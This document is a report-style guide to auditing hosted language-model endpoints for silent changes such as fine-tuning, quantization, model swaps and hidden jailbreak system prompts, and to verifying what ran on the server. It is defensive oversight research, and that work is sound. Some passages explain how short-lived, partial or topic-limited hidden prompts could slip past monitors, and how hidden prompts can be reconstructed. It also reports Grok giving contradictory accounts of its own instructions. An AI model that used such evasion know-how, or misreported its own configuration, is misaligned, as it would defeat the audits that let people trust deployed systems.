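To measure sensitivity, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. Some copies were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had between 0.1% and all of their weights removed, or had random noise added to the weights. The logprob study used five models with up to 8 billion weights, and the B3IT study used nine with up to 9 billion and added even smaller changes.

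Both studies report accuracy as an AUC, which here means the chance that a comparison with an altered copy scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5. This AUC is different from the power AUC in the previous section.

| | Logprob tracking | B3IT | Stability Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the endpoint must offer | Logprobs for the first token | Text at temperature 0, with the first token visible | Text |
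| Requests per check | 1, pooled with those of earlier hours | 15 | 800 |
| Cost of a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 | Not published |
| AUC on TinyChange | 0.915 | About 0.9 | Not tested |

The two AUCs come from different sets of models and changes. When the B3IT study ran both methods on the same set, logprob tracking did slightly better. Both methods could usually detect a single step of fine-tuning, but they were less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights far less.

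Older approaches cost much more than logprob tracking. In the logprob study, the maximum mean discrepancy test scored 0.670 and would cost $146 a year, while a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year. The confidence intervals for the algebra questions and logprob tracking overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. A volunteer project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

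Stability Monitor's cost depends on the length of its prompts. If each request used 20 input tokens and 5 output tokens, a fingerprint would cost about 10 cents at the same prices. Taking one every four hours would cost roughly $210 a year.

Access is a bigger obstacle than money for the cheaper methods. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, only 164 (23%) returned logprobs when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues requested them. Access can also be lost later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

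Border inputs work on more endpoints. The B3IT study searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 76% of them after trying up to 2,000 prompts each. Including models that must write out some reasoning before answering raised the figure to 78%. The search was impossible on two endpoints because the host hid the reasoning, including the first token.

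### The false-alarm problem

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm once in every 20 checks on average. An auditor who tests one endpoint every hour makes 8,760 checks a year and can expect 438 false alarms, even if the provider never changes the product. With 189 endpoints, the total would be about 83,000, too many for the auditor to pick out the real changes.

*Who Drifted* (2026), which studies the related problem of monitoring AI graders, reran an ordinary 5% significance test after every new observation on data streams in which nothing had changed. The test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams that did change, some of the apparent detections were also false, because the alarm went off before the change.

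One remedy is a stricter limit. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly checks below 5%, an alarm would need a p-value below 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006. Ten replies per group are too few to reach that limit, because there are only 184,756 ways to split 20 replies into two groups of 10. Swapping the groups gives the same *S*, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. The auditor would need more replies per check and hundreds of thousands of shuffles.

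For their field study, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the p-value with a much cruder rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them and calculated *S*. They reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also greater than 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. They give no false alarm rate for the rule, but it produced no alarms in the equivalent of 6.9 years of monitoring OpenAI endpoints, where a test at the 5% level would have produced about 3,000.

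This rule is less sensitive as a result. Logprob tracking can detect one step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but this rule would miss many changes of that size. It could also miss a gradual rollout, because each day's replies might differ only a little from the previous day's. Comparing replies with a fixed baseline is better for detecting slow changes.

Stability Monitor uses e-values, which let an auditor check as often as necessary. An e-value works like a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each check by a factor that averages no more than 1 if the hypothesis is true. One such factor is 1/(2√*p*), where *p* is the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.81 nearly halves it. If the auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is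 at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule of setting the threshold at 1/*α* for a false alarm rate of *α*.

With this factor, two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the stake to 25 and set off the alarm, but an isolated 0.01 doesn't. Small changes take longer to detect. If each check raised the stake by 18%, it would reach 20 after about 18 checks, as many as the small temperature change took. This is only an illustration, because Leshin and colleagues don't publish their threshold.

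The guarantee assumes that each p-value is valid given the earlier ones. Stability Monitor compares every fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would affect every later check. An auditor can reduce this risk by recording the baseline over several days and at different hours, and by checking that its parts agree before monitoring starts.

### Changes found on commercial endpoints

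Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They sent hourly requests, collected over 1.7 million responses, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. "Endpoint-years" in the table is the total monitoring time across a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years |
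|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the published weights don't change. The researchers monitored more open models than closed ones, but the open models also changed more often, with about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year compared with about 0.3 for closed models. These rates assume that OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models and the other hosts served only open ones.

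Nobody has confirmed what caused any of these changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm, on a Chutes endpoint, probably came from a cosmetic change in how the host converts tokens into text, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Two of the 37 alarms came from free endpoints whose paid versions changed too, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

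The B3IT study monitored fewer endpoints for a shorter time. It checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, all from an earlier list of 93 candidates and each with at least one border input. It counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. Eight endpoints met this condition.

One of the eight changes has a documented explanation. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights, and announced this in its public changelog. Customers who didn't read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model without knowing it had been replaced. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer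 version on 23 January, and the researchers suspect that the other two hosts did something similar.

Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies covered different hosts and used different alarm rules, so the higher rate isn't evidence that changes became more frequent.

Leshin and colleagues found large differences between hosts of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, set off none. The researchers don't identify the cause, but DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over machines with different hardware or software. Monitoring is of little use for an endpoint like that, because an alarm caused by a hidden prompt would look like all the others.

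Over two days that month, each host's fingerprints also resembled one another more than they resembled any competitor's. An auditor could use this to detect that a reseller had switched hosts, which is a common and usually innocent reason for a change.

These changes matter for safety even if none were malicious. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one customers get. A refusal test run before the change may then no longer apply.

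### Would monitoring reveal a hidden prompt?

The benchmark results don't show whether these methods can detect a changed system prompt, because TinyChange alters the model's weights but not its system prompt. The logprob and B3IT papers both list system prompt changes as detection targets, but neither tests one. Leshin and colleagues also name system prompts as a possible cause of instability, but don't include them in the five changes they test.

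There is a good theoretical reason to expect the methods to work. A system prompt comes before the "x", so the model uses it to calculate its first token. Adding several hundred tokens of instructions should move the probabilities much more than one step of fine-tuning does, so a new system prompt would probably break most of the ties that B3IT relies on.

The closest direct test is in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, from October 2026. Its method sends an endpoint five simple questions, 50 times each, such as picking a letter, number or colour. It then compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question, using a chi-squared test for each question and combining the five p-values. A check costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, depending on the model. The researchers kept four current models the same but changed their prompts or settings in up to 26 ways, and ran 100 checks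 on each combination.

The test's detection rate varied with the model and the size of the change. On GPT-6 Sol, it caught every change classed as large, which included a new persona, a long piece of neutral context and instructions to prefer certain options. On GLM-5.3, it caught them at least 94% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash, it caught most large changes every time but missed some in all 100 checks. On Claude, it caught minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt or limiting the length of answers, at most 31% of the time.

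The misses on Claude matter to an auditor because all the large changes tested on that model involved added text, not sampling settings. A likely explanation is that the model almost always gives the same answer to some questions. If it says "blue" 99% of the time, a new persona may not change that. An auditor should therefore choose questions on which the endpoint's answers are divided, which is also the idea behind border inputs.

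*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 288,000 responses from four model families to test whether a company could recognise its own system prompt in someone else's product. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the outputs, and the method recognised prompts on the same model with an AUC of 0.876. But on one task with short answers, adding a single sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. This suggests that even one harmless sentence about style can change the outputs a lot. It would probably set off an alarm, and the alarm wouldn't show whether the new text was about tone or about ignoring safety rules.

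None of these studies put a jailbreak into the system prompt of a live product and checked whether monitoring detected it. Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, but against a reference model. A long, permanent jailbreak applied to all requests would probably set off most of these alarms. Three other kinds seem much less likely to do so.

A brief change may end before it triggers an alarm. The July 2025 instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were live for 16 hours. In the logprob study's 24-hour window, at most 16 of the 24 replies could have come from the altered version, so the average would have moved by at most two thirds of the full shift. *S* would then have passed 1.0 only if the full shift was greater than 1.5. The B3IT study's rule would not have detected a 16-hour change, because it required a change to last four days.

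A prompt that reaches only part of the traffic has a similar effect. If a tenth of the requests get it, the averages move by a tenth of the full shift, so the full shift would have to exceed 10 to meet the same condition. A shift of 10 makes a token about 22,000 times more or less likely. Looking at individual replies would help, since a tenth of them should form a separate cluster.

Finally, a provider might add the jailbreak only to requests on certain subjects, in which case the reply to "x" would never change. The auditor could therefore also track logprobs for a few requests that the model normally declines. In the invented example from the second section, a hidden prompt lowered the share of answers that begin with a refusal from 97% to 10%. If all those refusals started with the same token, its logprob would drop from −0.03 to −2.3, and a few calls could reveal the drop. Nobody seems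 to have tested this, and it would work less well on newer models, which word their refusals in more varied ways.

### The Grok bot and the Grok API

Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues cite the three Grok incidents of 2025 as a reason to monitor endpoints. But all three concerned the version of Grok that xAI runs on X, and the logprob study monitored 14 endpoints of xAI's API. An edit to the X account's instructions need not affect the API, so the monitoring could have worked perfectly without detecting such an edit. The study's one suspected change at xAI was on the Grok 4 API. Its cause is unknown, and no evidence links it to the X account.

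Monitoring the X account itself would be harder. It doesn't return logprobs or let users set the temperature, so neither logprob tracking nor B3IT would work as designed. An auditor could post the same ordinary questions from a test account every few hours and compare the text of the replies, much as Stability Monitor does, but each check would have to use far fewer than 800 requests. Grok's answers also vary with the current posts and news it finds when it searches. The auditor could reduce that variation by asking questions whose answers don't depend on the news, such as how long to boil an egg. Such questions would also have been enough to detect the change in May 2025, when Grok brought up South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and television.

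## Identifying which component changed

Once a test shows that an endpoint's answers differ from those of a reference model or a baseline, the auditor has to find out why by examining which answers changed and how, and then trying to reproduce the change.

### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall across many subjects | Hidden jailbreak prompt, lost safety prompt, harmful fine-tuning, 4-bit quantization, failed filter | Compare the refusal rate with that of the reference model with no system prompt |
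| One subject intrudes everywhere | Edited system prompt, saved memories on the account, less often fine-tuning | Ask unrelated questions from new accounts, in the app and through the API |
| A new persona appears | Edited system prompt, new default character, different model | Ask about obscure facts that the claimed model is known to get right or wrong |
| Stray characters or wrong scripts | Sampling bug, temperature too high, damaged weights, failing hardware | Repeat the request at temperature 0 and count the errors per thousand tokens |
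| Only some requests change | One faulty server, staged rollout, partial substitution, a prompt that concerns one subject | Repeat identical requests, then group the answers by account, hour and subject |
| Only long or only short requests change | Routing by length, cut-off conversation, compressed cache | Pad one question with neutral text to several lengths |
| Only formatting differs | Chat template, conversion of tokens into text, clean-up after generation | Compare token counts, remove the formatting difference and repeat the test |

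The first check can rule out a lost safety prompt. The check on obscure facts helps distinguish a persona from a substitute model, because a prompt that changes a model's tone usually doesn't change its knowledge.

Each symptom has several possible causes because every component before the output filter affects the answer by changing either the probabilities of the next token or how the software picks a token from them. Very different changes can produce the same output probabilities. For example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 or adding a mild jailbreak prompt could each increase a model's chance of complying with a dangerous request from 3% to 9%.

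An auditor left with two explanations should look for another question on which they predict different results. Suppose the model normally answers "blue" 97% of the time when asked to pick a colour, and "green" otherwise. The higher temperature would lower "blue" to 91%, while a system prompt about dangerous requests might leave it at 97%.

Most change detectors can't identify which component changed. The border-input method of Chauvin and colleagues, for example, raises the same alarm whatever the cause. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that compares statistics of text samples collected at different times. The test responds both to a new model and to subtle prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text a model processes.

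### Matching candidate configurations

An auditor who has the weights can run the reference model in each suspected configuration and see which one behaves like the endpoint:

1. List the configurations that could explain the symptom, including the harmless ones.
2. Set up each one on the reference model, changing one thing at a time, such as the system prompt, the template, the temperature or the precision.
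3. Test the endpoint against each version, for instance with RUT, using that version as the reference.
4. Drop every version that the test rejects, and test the survivors again on new questions.
5. If no version survives, try two changes at once.

*DiFR* did something similar with five companies that were hosting Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. It used four local versions of the model for comparison: one at 16 bits, one with 8-bit weights, one with 4-bit weights, and one with an 8-bit KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token. Each host and each local version received the same 2,000 prompts at temperature 0, with answers of up to 500 tokens.

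They then ran every answer through the 16-bit version and looked at its logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. Where the endpoint hadn't picked the token with the highest logit, they recorded the gap between that logit and the picked token's logit, up to a fixed maximum. An answer of five tokens with gaps of 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0 would average 0.1.

Groq's average fell between those of the 16-bit version and the version with the 8-bit cache, which is consistent with the near-16-bit precision it advertised. Silicon Flow was close to the 8-bit version, also as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The researchers inspected Cerebras and DeepInfra by hand and found that both used an earlier Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the gap. They didn't separate the template's effect from those of other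 possible differences, though running the reference model with the older template would have been a good way to do so.

A check at temperature 0 can catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't cover requests at other temperatures. For those, the auditor needs a shared seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices. If the host accepts a seed and the auditor knows the host's sampling code, the reference model should pick the same token as the host more than 98% of the time. The pattern of the remaining gaps can help identify the cause. The table gives *DiFR*'s figures for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column is the share of tokens that the reference's sampling settings would have excluded, and the last two columns describe the gaps for all other tokens.

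| What the researchers changed | Excluded tokens | 99% of gaps are at most | 99.9% of gaps are at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.29% | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.25% | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.92% | 1.04 | 2.69 |
| Temperature of 1.1, not 1.0 | 0.85% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Top-p of 0.85, not 0.95 | 0.00% | 1.12 | 3.48 |
| Random pick from the top 2 tokens, 1% of the time | 0.28% | 0.00 | 2.45 |
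| Random pick from the top 32 tokens, 1% of the time | 0.91% | 0.00 | 1.39 |

The 4-bit weights and the higher temperature produce similar shares of excluded tokens, but the gaps are much larger with the 4-bit weights. The sampling bug with two tokens leaves at least 99% of the gaps at zero and makes a few very large. A low top-p produces large gaps but no excluded tokens, because the endpoint samples from a narrower set of tokens than the reference does. The 8-bit weights and the 8-bit cache give almost the same results, so an auditor couldn't use these figures to tell them apart.

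Harmless differences can also resemble faults. On a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software with equivalent settings produced gaps comparable to those from an 8-bit cache, so the list of candidates should include other serving software. Hardware can leave traces too. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) reports telling different graphics chips apart from a model's inputs and outputs with 83.9% to 100% accuracy, but in a white-box setting, where the tester has access to the model itself.

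Many hosts won't accept a seed. The auditor can then use the average log-probability of the tokens, but this takes about five to ten times as much text to detect faults such as quantization. With a closed model, the auditor can try candidate system prompts through the developer's API but can't change the template or the precision.

### A worked case

In this invented example, a charity runs an advice line on an open-weight model and pays a host that advertises the plain model at 16-bit precision. Every Monday the charity's auditor sends the endpoint 200 requests that the model normally refuses and 100 ordinary questions. One week the endpoint refuses 152 of the 200 requests, down from 190 a month earlier, and RUT finds that the answers to the ordinary questions no longer match the reference model's.

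The auditor repeats the test on Tuesday with new requests and gets almost the same result. The host has announced no update. The host's prompt token counts match the auditor's own, so they show no sign of added text, although a dishonest host could report false counts. Refusals have fallen on all ten subjects, for short and long requests, at every hour and from three accounts, which makes a single faulty server unlikely. The reference model refuses 190 requests without any system prompt, so a lost safety prompt can't explain the drop.

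The remaining possible causes include a hidden jailbreak system prompt. The auditor sets up six versions of the reference model and tests the endpoint against each.

| Version of the reference model | Refusals out of 200 | RUT p-value against the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 16 bits | 190 | Below 0.001 |
| Older chat template | 188 | Below 0.001 |
| Temperature of 1.3, not 1 | 184 | Below 0.001 |
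| 4-bit copy, GPTQ method | 176 | 0.004 |
| 4-bit copy, AWQ method | 149 | 0.38 |
| Known jailbreak persona in the system prompt | 61 | Below 0.001 |

The tests rule out every candidate except the AWQ copy. Since it was the best match of six, the auditor tests it again with new questions and requests. It matches again, with a p-value of 0.52 and 150 refusals compared with the endpoint's 154. A milder jailbreak prompt could also bring refusals down to about 76%, but it would be unlikely to change the wording of answers to ordinary questions in the same way as the AWQ copy does.

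The auditor reports that the endpoint's answers match a 4-bit AWQ copy rather than the advertised model. The auditor doesn't accuse the host of cheating, because the outputs can't show whether the switch was deliberate. When the charity asks for the deployment log and the checksum of the weights file, the host finds that a weekend migration loaded the wrong file. If no version had matched, the auditor would have had to report a real change with an unknown cause.

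### Testing for a known prompt

Sometimes the auditor already has the text of a prompt and wants to know whether an endpoint is using it. The prompt might be a jailbreak that circulates online, one that the provider claims to use, or the auditor's own safety instructions, which a reseller is supposed to pass on. The basic test is to run the reference model with and without the prompt and see which version's outputs match the endpoint's. A negative result doesn't rule out an edited copy. In the fingerprinting study by Chen, Gao and colleagues, adding one sentence about tone made a prompt almost unrecognisable on one task.

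*PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gets a clearer signal by marking the prompt in advance. The method is meant for companies that suspect someone has stolen their system prompt. The owner adds a few tokens to the prompt and uses an optimisation program to find a matching verification query. A model with the marked prompt responds to that query by producing a chosen phrase over and over. The repetition helps the signal survive random sampling. The owner sends the query to the suspect product and searches the answer for a passage similar enough to the phrase.

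The method needs only the text of the answer. In tests on Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek models, the output was 99.3% similar to the chosen phrase on average, and the mark lowered the prompt's accuracy on ordinary tasks by at most 0.6%. The method also changes some tokens in the main prompt so that deleting the mark would make the prompt work worse.

An app maker could use the same idea to check that its safety prompt still reaches the model. The test can't detect an unknown jailbreak prompt, because nobody has marked it. It also can't show that the marked prompt is the only one in use. To create the mark, the app maker needs the weights of the model or of a similar one.

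### Reconstructing an unknown prompt

Researchers have also tried to infer a model's hidden prompt from its outputs, which they call language model inversion. They usually train a second model on many prompts paired with their outputs, until it can guess the prompt behind new outputs. The methods differ mainly in what they need from the endpoint.

The full list of next-token probabilities is the richest source of information about a hidden prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) describes a method that recovers prompts from these lists, collected over several steps of an answer. The method can compress the lists heavily because they have far fewer degrees of freedom than the vocabulary has tokens. It recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, and in one test the rate rose from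 17% to 60%. The paper also reports strong results on hidden system messages, which are harder to recover.

Few auditors can get the full list of token probabilities. According to *PTP* (2026), an earlier method that relies on full probabilities needs as many responses as the vocabulary size times the bits of precision. For Llama 3, with 128,256 tokens at 16 bits, that would be about two million responses.

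Other methods use only text. *PTP* describes a 2024 method called output2prompt, which needs about 64 answers from the same hidden prompt and mostly recovers a prompt with a similar meaning, not the exact words. *PTP*'s own method is meant to recover nearly exact text from a single answer. The method in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) uses one answer to recover a user's prompt but several to recover a system prompt. A single short answer probably reveals little about most of a long system prompt. Some commercial prompts contain more than 20,000 words, and these methods may not work as well on them.

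A rough reconstruction may still be enough, because an auditor mainly needs to know whether the hidden text cancels safety rules or asks for a formal tone. But the reconstructing model can fill gaps with phrases that were common in its training examples, so fluent wording isn't evidence that the text is right. The auditor should add the reconstruction to the list of candidates, run the reference model with it and check whether the answers match the endpoint's. If they do, the endpoint may have that prompt or another with similar effects.

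### Asking the model

Asking a chatbot whether someone has changed its instructions can produce contradictory answers. Reporters and users found this with Grok in May 2025, when its account on X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok attributed the behavior to instructions from its creators. According to The Daily Beast, CNBC asked Grok on Wednesday 14 May whether someone had programmed it to discuss the subject, and Grok replied that it appeared to have been instructed to.

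By Thursday morning Grok's answer had changed, and it replied to CNBC, "No, I wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies" (NBC DFW, 2025). Another reply attributed the behaviour to a glitch involving over-weighted training data. Late that day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change, which Newsday (2025) attributes to an employee. Grok's first replies were closest to the company's account, but nobody could have known that from the replies alone.

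A chatbot generates statements about itself the same way it generates any other answer, so the wording of the question or instructions to keep the prompt secret can influence them. On X, Grok may also have repeated theories from posts and news stories. A model also has no memory of earlier system prompts. If xAI had restored the old text by Thursday morning, Grok's prompt no longer contained any trace of the edit. A denial on Thursday was therefore almost no evidence about the prompt Grok had used on Wednesday.

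Self-reports are even less useful for changes outside the prompt. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) used 240 versions of questions to ask four models with 8 to 32 billion weights whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights had. The 8-bit copies answered almost the same way as the originals. Some 4-bit copies reported quantization more often and others didn't, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. Showing the models their own earlier answers didn't help.

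The researchers then looked for traces of quantization that might be missing from the models' self-reports. A classifier that labeled generated texts as coming from 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit models was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A similar classifier was right almost every time when it used internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. So a host can easily find evidence of quantization on its own servers, but a single answer contains very little of that evidence.

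Comparing texts side by side works better than classifying them one at a time. After training, models could pick out the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time when they saw answers from all three versions together, but their accuracy on single texts rose only from 33% to about 38%.

A chatbot's description of its instructions is more useful if it quotes them at length and gives the same text in separate conversations from different user accounts. A model that invents its instructions will usually invent different ones each time. The quotation may still be incomplete or a decoy, so it too should go on the list of candidates.

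### Records that only the provider has

Even when outputs perfectly match those expected from a candidate configuration, they can't show who made the change or whether it was intentional, though the provider's records might.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What text did the model receive? | The complete string after the chat template, saved for a sample of requests |
| Who changed the prompt, and who approved it? | The version history, with names, times and reviews |
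| Which weights produced the answer? | The checksum and precision of the file on each server |
| Which requests did the change reach? | Routing logs with the server, software version and share of traffic |
| Did the sampler work as intended? | The settings and random seed for each request |
| Did the filter run? | The filter's decisions and error messages |

The complete string is especially useful because it shows what the template did to the prompt. A company can have the right system prompt in its configuration file and still send the model something else. In the vLLM case, the saved string would have shown that the tokens opening the assistant's turn were missing.

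Public prompts with a change history let outsiders check some of this. Their value depends on whether the public copy matches the prompt in use, and Grok's did not in July 2025.

A provider that wants to keep its prompt secret could publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which is a short code calculated from the prompt and a random number. The code doesn't reveal the prompt, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the prompt. An investigator who later sees the prompt can confirm that it is the one the provider committed to, but the code doesn't prove that the provider used it for any particular answer.

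### Proving what ran on the server

Logs can be wrong, and a dishonest provider can edit them. Several groups have therefore designed ways for a provider to prove how it produced an answer.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal activations. Once every 32 tokens, it encodes the 128 largest values from the last layer in 258 bytes. A verifier with the claimed model's weights runs the prompt and answer through that model and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The largest values vary least between chips, so differences in hardware cause few mismatches.

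Tests of the fingerprinting method used three hidden prompts. One advertised a vitamin supplement, one told the model to avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty, and one told it to praise tacos. A fingerprint failed if more than 38 of its 128 values differed in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. The three hidden prompts produced at least 95, 74 and 67 mismatches, respectively, so the method caught all of them. It also caught every substitute model. According to the paper, small prompt edits and 8-bit precision are harder to detect.

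*DiFR* points out a more serious weakness, which is that a dishonest provider could generate the text in some other way and then calculate the fingerprint with the claimed model. The fingerprint proves that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so it wouldn't reliably expose a provider determined to hide a jailbreak. The shared seed mostly solves this problem, because the claimed model, prompt and seed together determine nearly every token. In *DiFR*'s tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. For both methods, the verifier needs the weights and the system prompt that the provider claims to use.

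The provider of a closed model would need to prove its calculations without revealing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs can do this in principle, but they are slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and 18 days to check the proof.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by requiring proofs for only a few answers. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model. An auditor then sends requests that look like any other user's and, after receiving the answers, asks the provider to prove how far the logits behind them were from the full-precision model's. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each proof has a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest answer, each audited request has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and auditing about 3,000 requests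 gives a 95% chance of catching it. That is a tiny share of requests for a service that handles billions a day, and the prototype slowed the server by only about 1%.

*IMMACULATE* is designed to catch providers that cheat to save or make money by using cheaper models, lowering precision or inflating token counts. A hidden jailbreak prompt involves none of these, so for the audit to cover one, the provider would also have to commit to the system prompt and prove that each audited request included it.

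Guo and colleagues are more sceptical than Cai and colleagues about trusted hardware. They cite a much larger slowdown, about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. They also object that the method works only on certain Nvidia chips, while some large providers use other chips, such as Google's TPUs.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws in Europe and California don't require companies to publish their system prompts or announce changes to their servers. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to be identifiable as AI. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give some information to businesses that build on the models. Under a voluntary code of practice tied to the Act, developers of the most capable models are also expected to include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. The public wouldn't normally see that report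 in full.

California's law on frontier models requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. An edited system prompt or a switch to 8-bit weights probably wouldn't count as substantial. Businesses that buy access to a model can ask for contract terms that require notice of such changes and let them inspect the logs. People who use a free chatbot have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.
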